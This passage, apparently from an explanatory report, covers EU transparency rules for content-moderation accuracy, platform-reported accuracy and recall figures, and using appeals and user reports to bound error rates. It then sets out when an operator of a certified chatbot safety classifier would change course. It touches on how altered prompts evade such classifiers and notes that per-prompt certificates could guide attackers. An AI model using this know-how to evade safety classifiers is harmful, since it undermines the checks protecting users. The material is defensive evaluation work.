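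*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires providers to report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each moderation system. Where possible, they should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. The regulation lists more than a dozen categories of illegal or prohibited content but does not require accuracy figures for each, so a classifier could stop detecting one rare harm without any required figure showing it. The required language breakdown covers only official EU languages, which excludes Arabic, Turkish and Yoruba.

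The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. The European Commission welcomed them in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found serious gaps. The paper counts only four of the eight largest social media platforms as having reported accuracy by language, and it says elsewhere that one of the four, LinkedIn, reported by country instead. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven.

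Accuracy alone is a poor measure. Overall, Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall, while YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content. Accuracy can be high despite low recall when harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones, although the platforms may also be calculating recall in different ways.

The EU's AI Act separately requires the instructions for high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, as quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*. An operator would need legal advice on whether its classifier, or the product that contains it, counts as high-risk and when the duty begins. None of these provisions requires certified accuracy.

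### What to publish, what to watch and when to withdraw

An operator that wants outsiders to be able to judge its decision has to publish more than the law requires. It should report recall by harm category and language for both the certified classifier and the uncertified alternative, at equal false-alarm rates, along with the number of test prompts and the results on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It should also explain the perturbation set, with examples of alterations inside and outside it, and state the share of altered prompts and the weights it used to make the decision. It should keep certificates for individual prompts private, since they could help attackers decide where to search.

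Appeals can reveal excessive false alarms even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that every successful appeal is a removal the platform admits was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a lower limit on wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The platform doesn't have to wait for all the appeals to conclude this, because later ones can only raise the count.

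The method can't show that a classifier is working well, since a low count may just mean few people appealed. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against using it as evidence of fairness. The method needs a target set in advance, which the DSA does not require. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, it can improve the figure by granting fewer appeals.

A chatbot operator could adapt the method to its false-alarm rate. If it promises a rate of at most 0.1% but reverses 1,500 refusals out of a million requests, the true rate is at least about 0.15%, assuming the reversals were right. This works only if people can appeal a refusal.

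On social media, user reports similarly put an upper limit on recall. If a platform removes a million posts and later confirms from reports that it missed 140,000 others, its recall can't exceed 87.7%. Chatbot operators can rely much less on user reports, because someone who wanted a harmful answer won't report getting one. They need fresh test prompts and regular reviews of requests on which the certified and ordinary classifiers disagree.

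The operator should decide before launch what would make it change course.

| What the operator finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| An alteration inside the perturbation set changes a certified label | Stop advertising the guarantee and check the proof and the code |
| Recall for a language or harm category is clearly below the floor | Return that group to the ordinary classifier |
| Successful appeals alone put the false-alarm rate above its target | Raise the threshold, then repeat the recall tests |
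| The altered share stays below break-even for several months | Withdraw the certified classifier from part of the traffic |
| The developer changes the model or its tokenizer | Recompute the certificates and repeat the tests |

With randomized smoothing, a small share of certificates can be invalid by chance, so a single failure doesn't necessarily mean the method is broken. A low share of altered inputs is also ambiguous, because the certified classifier may be deterring the attacks it was built to stop. Removing the classifier from part of the traffic would show whether those attacks return.

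Weekly tests in ten languages, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce about 26 false alarms a year, so the operator should retest on new prompts before withdrawing the classifier.

A breach of the floor can be hard to confirm even when it is real. If the floor is 60% and the test has 200 harmful prompts in a language, a measured recall between about 54% and 66% is too close to the floor to show whether the true recall is above or below it. If the operator keeps the certified classifier running until a larger test is ready, the people harmed by requests in that language bear the risk in the meantime. Going back to the ordinary classifier would, in the example, shift the risk to people harmed by altered requests.
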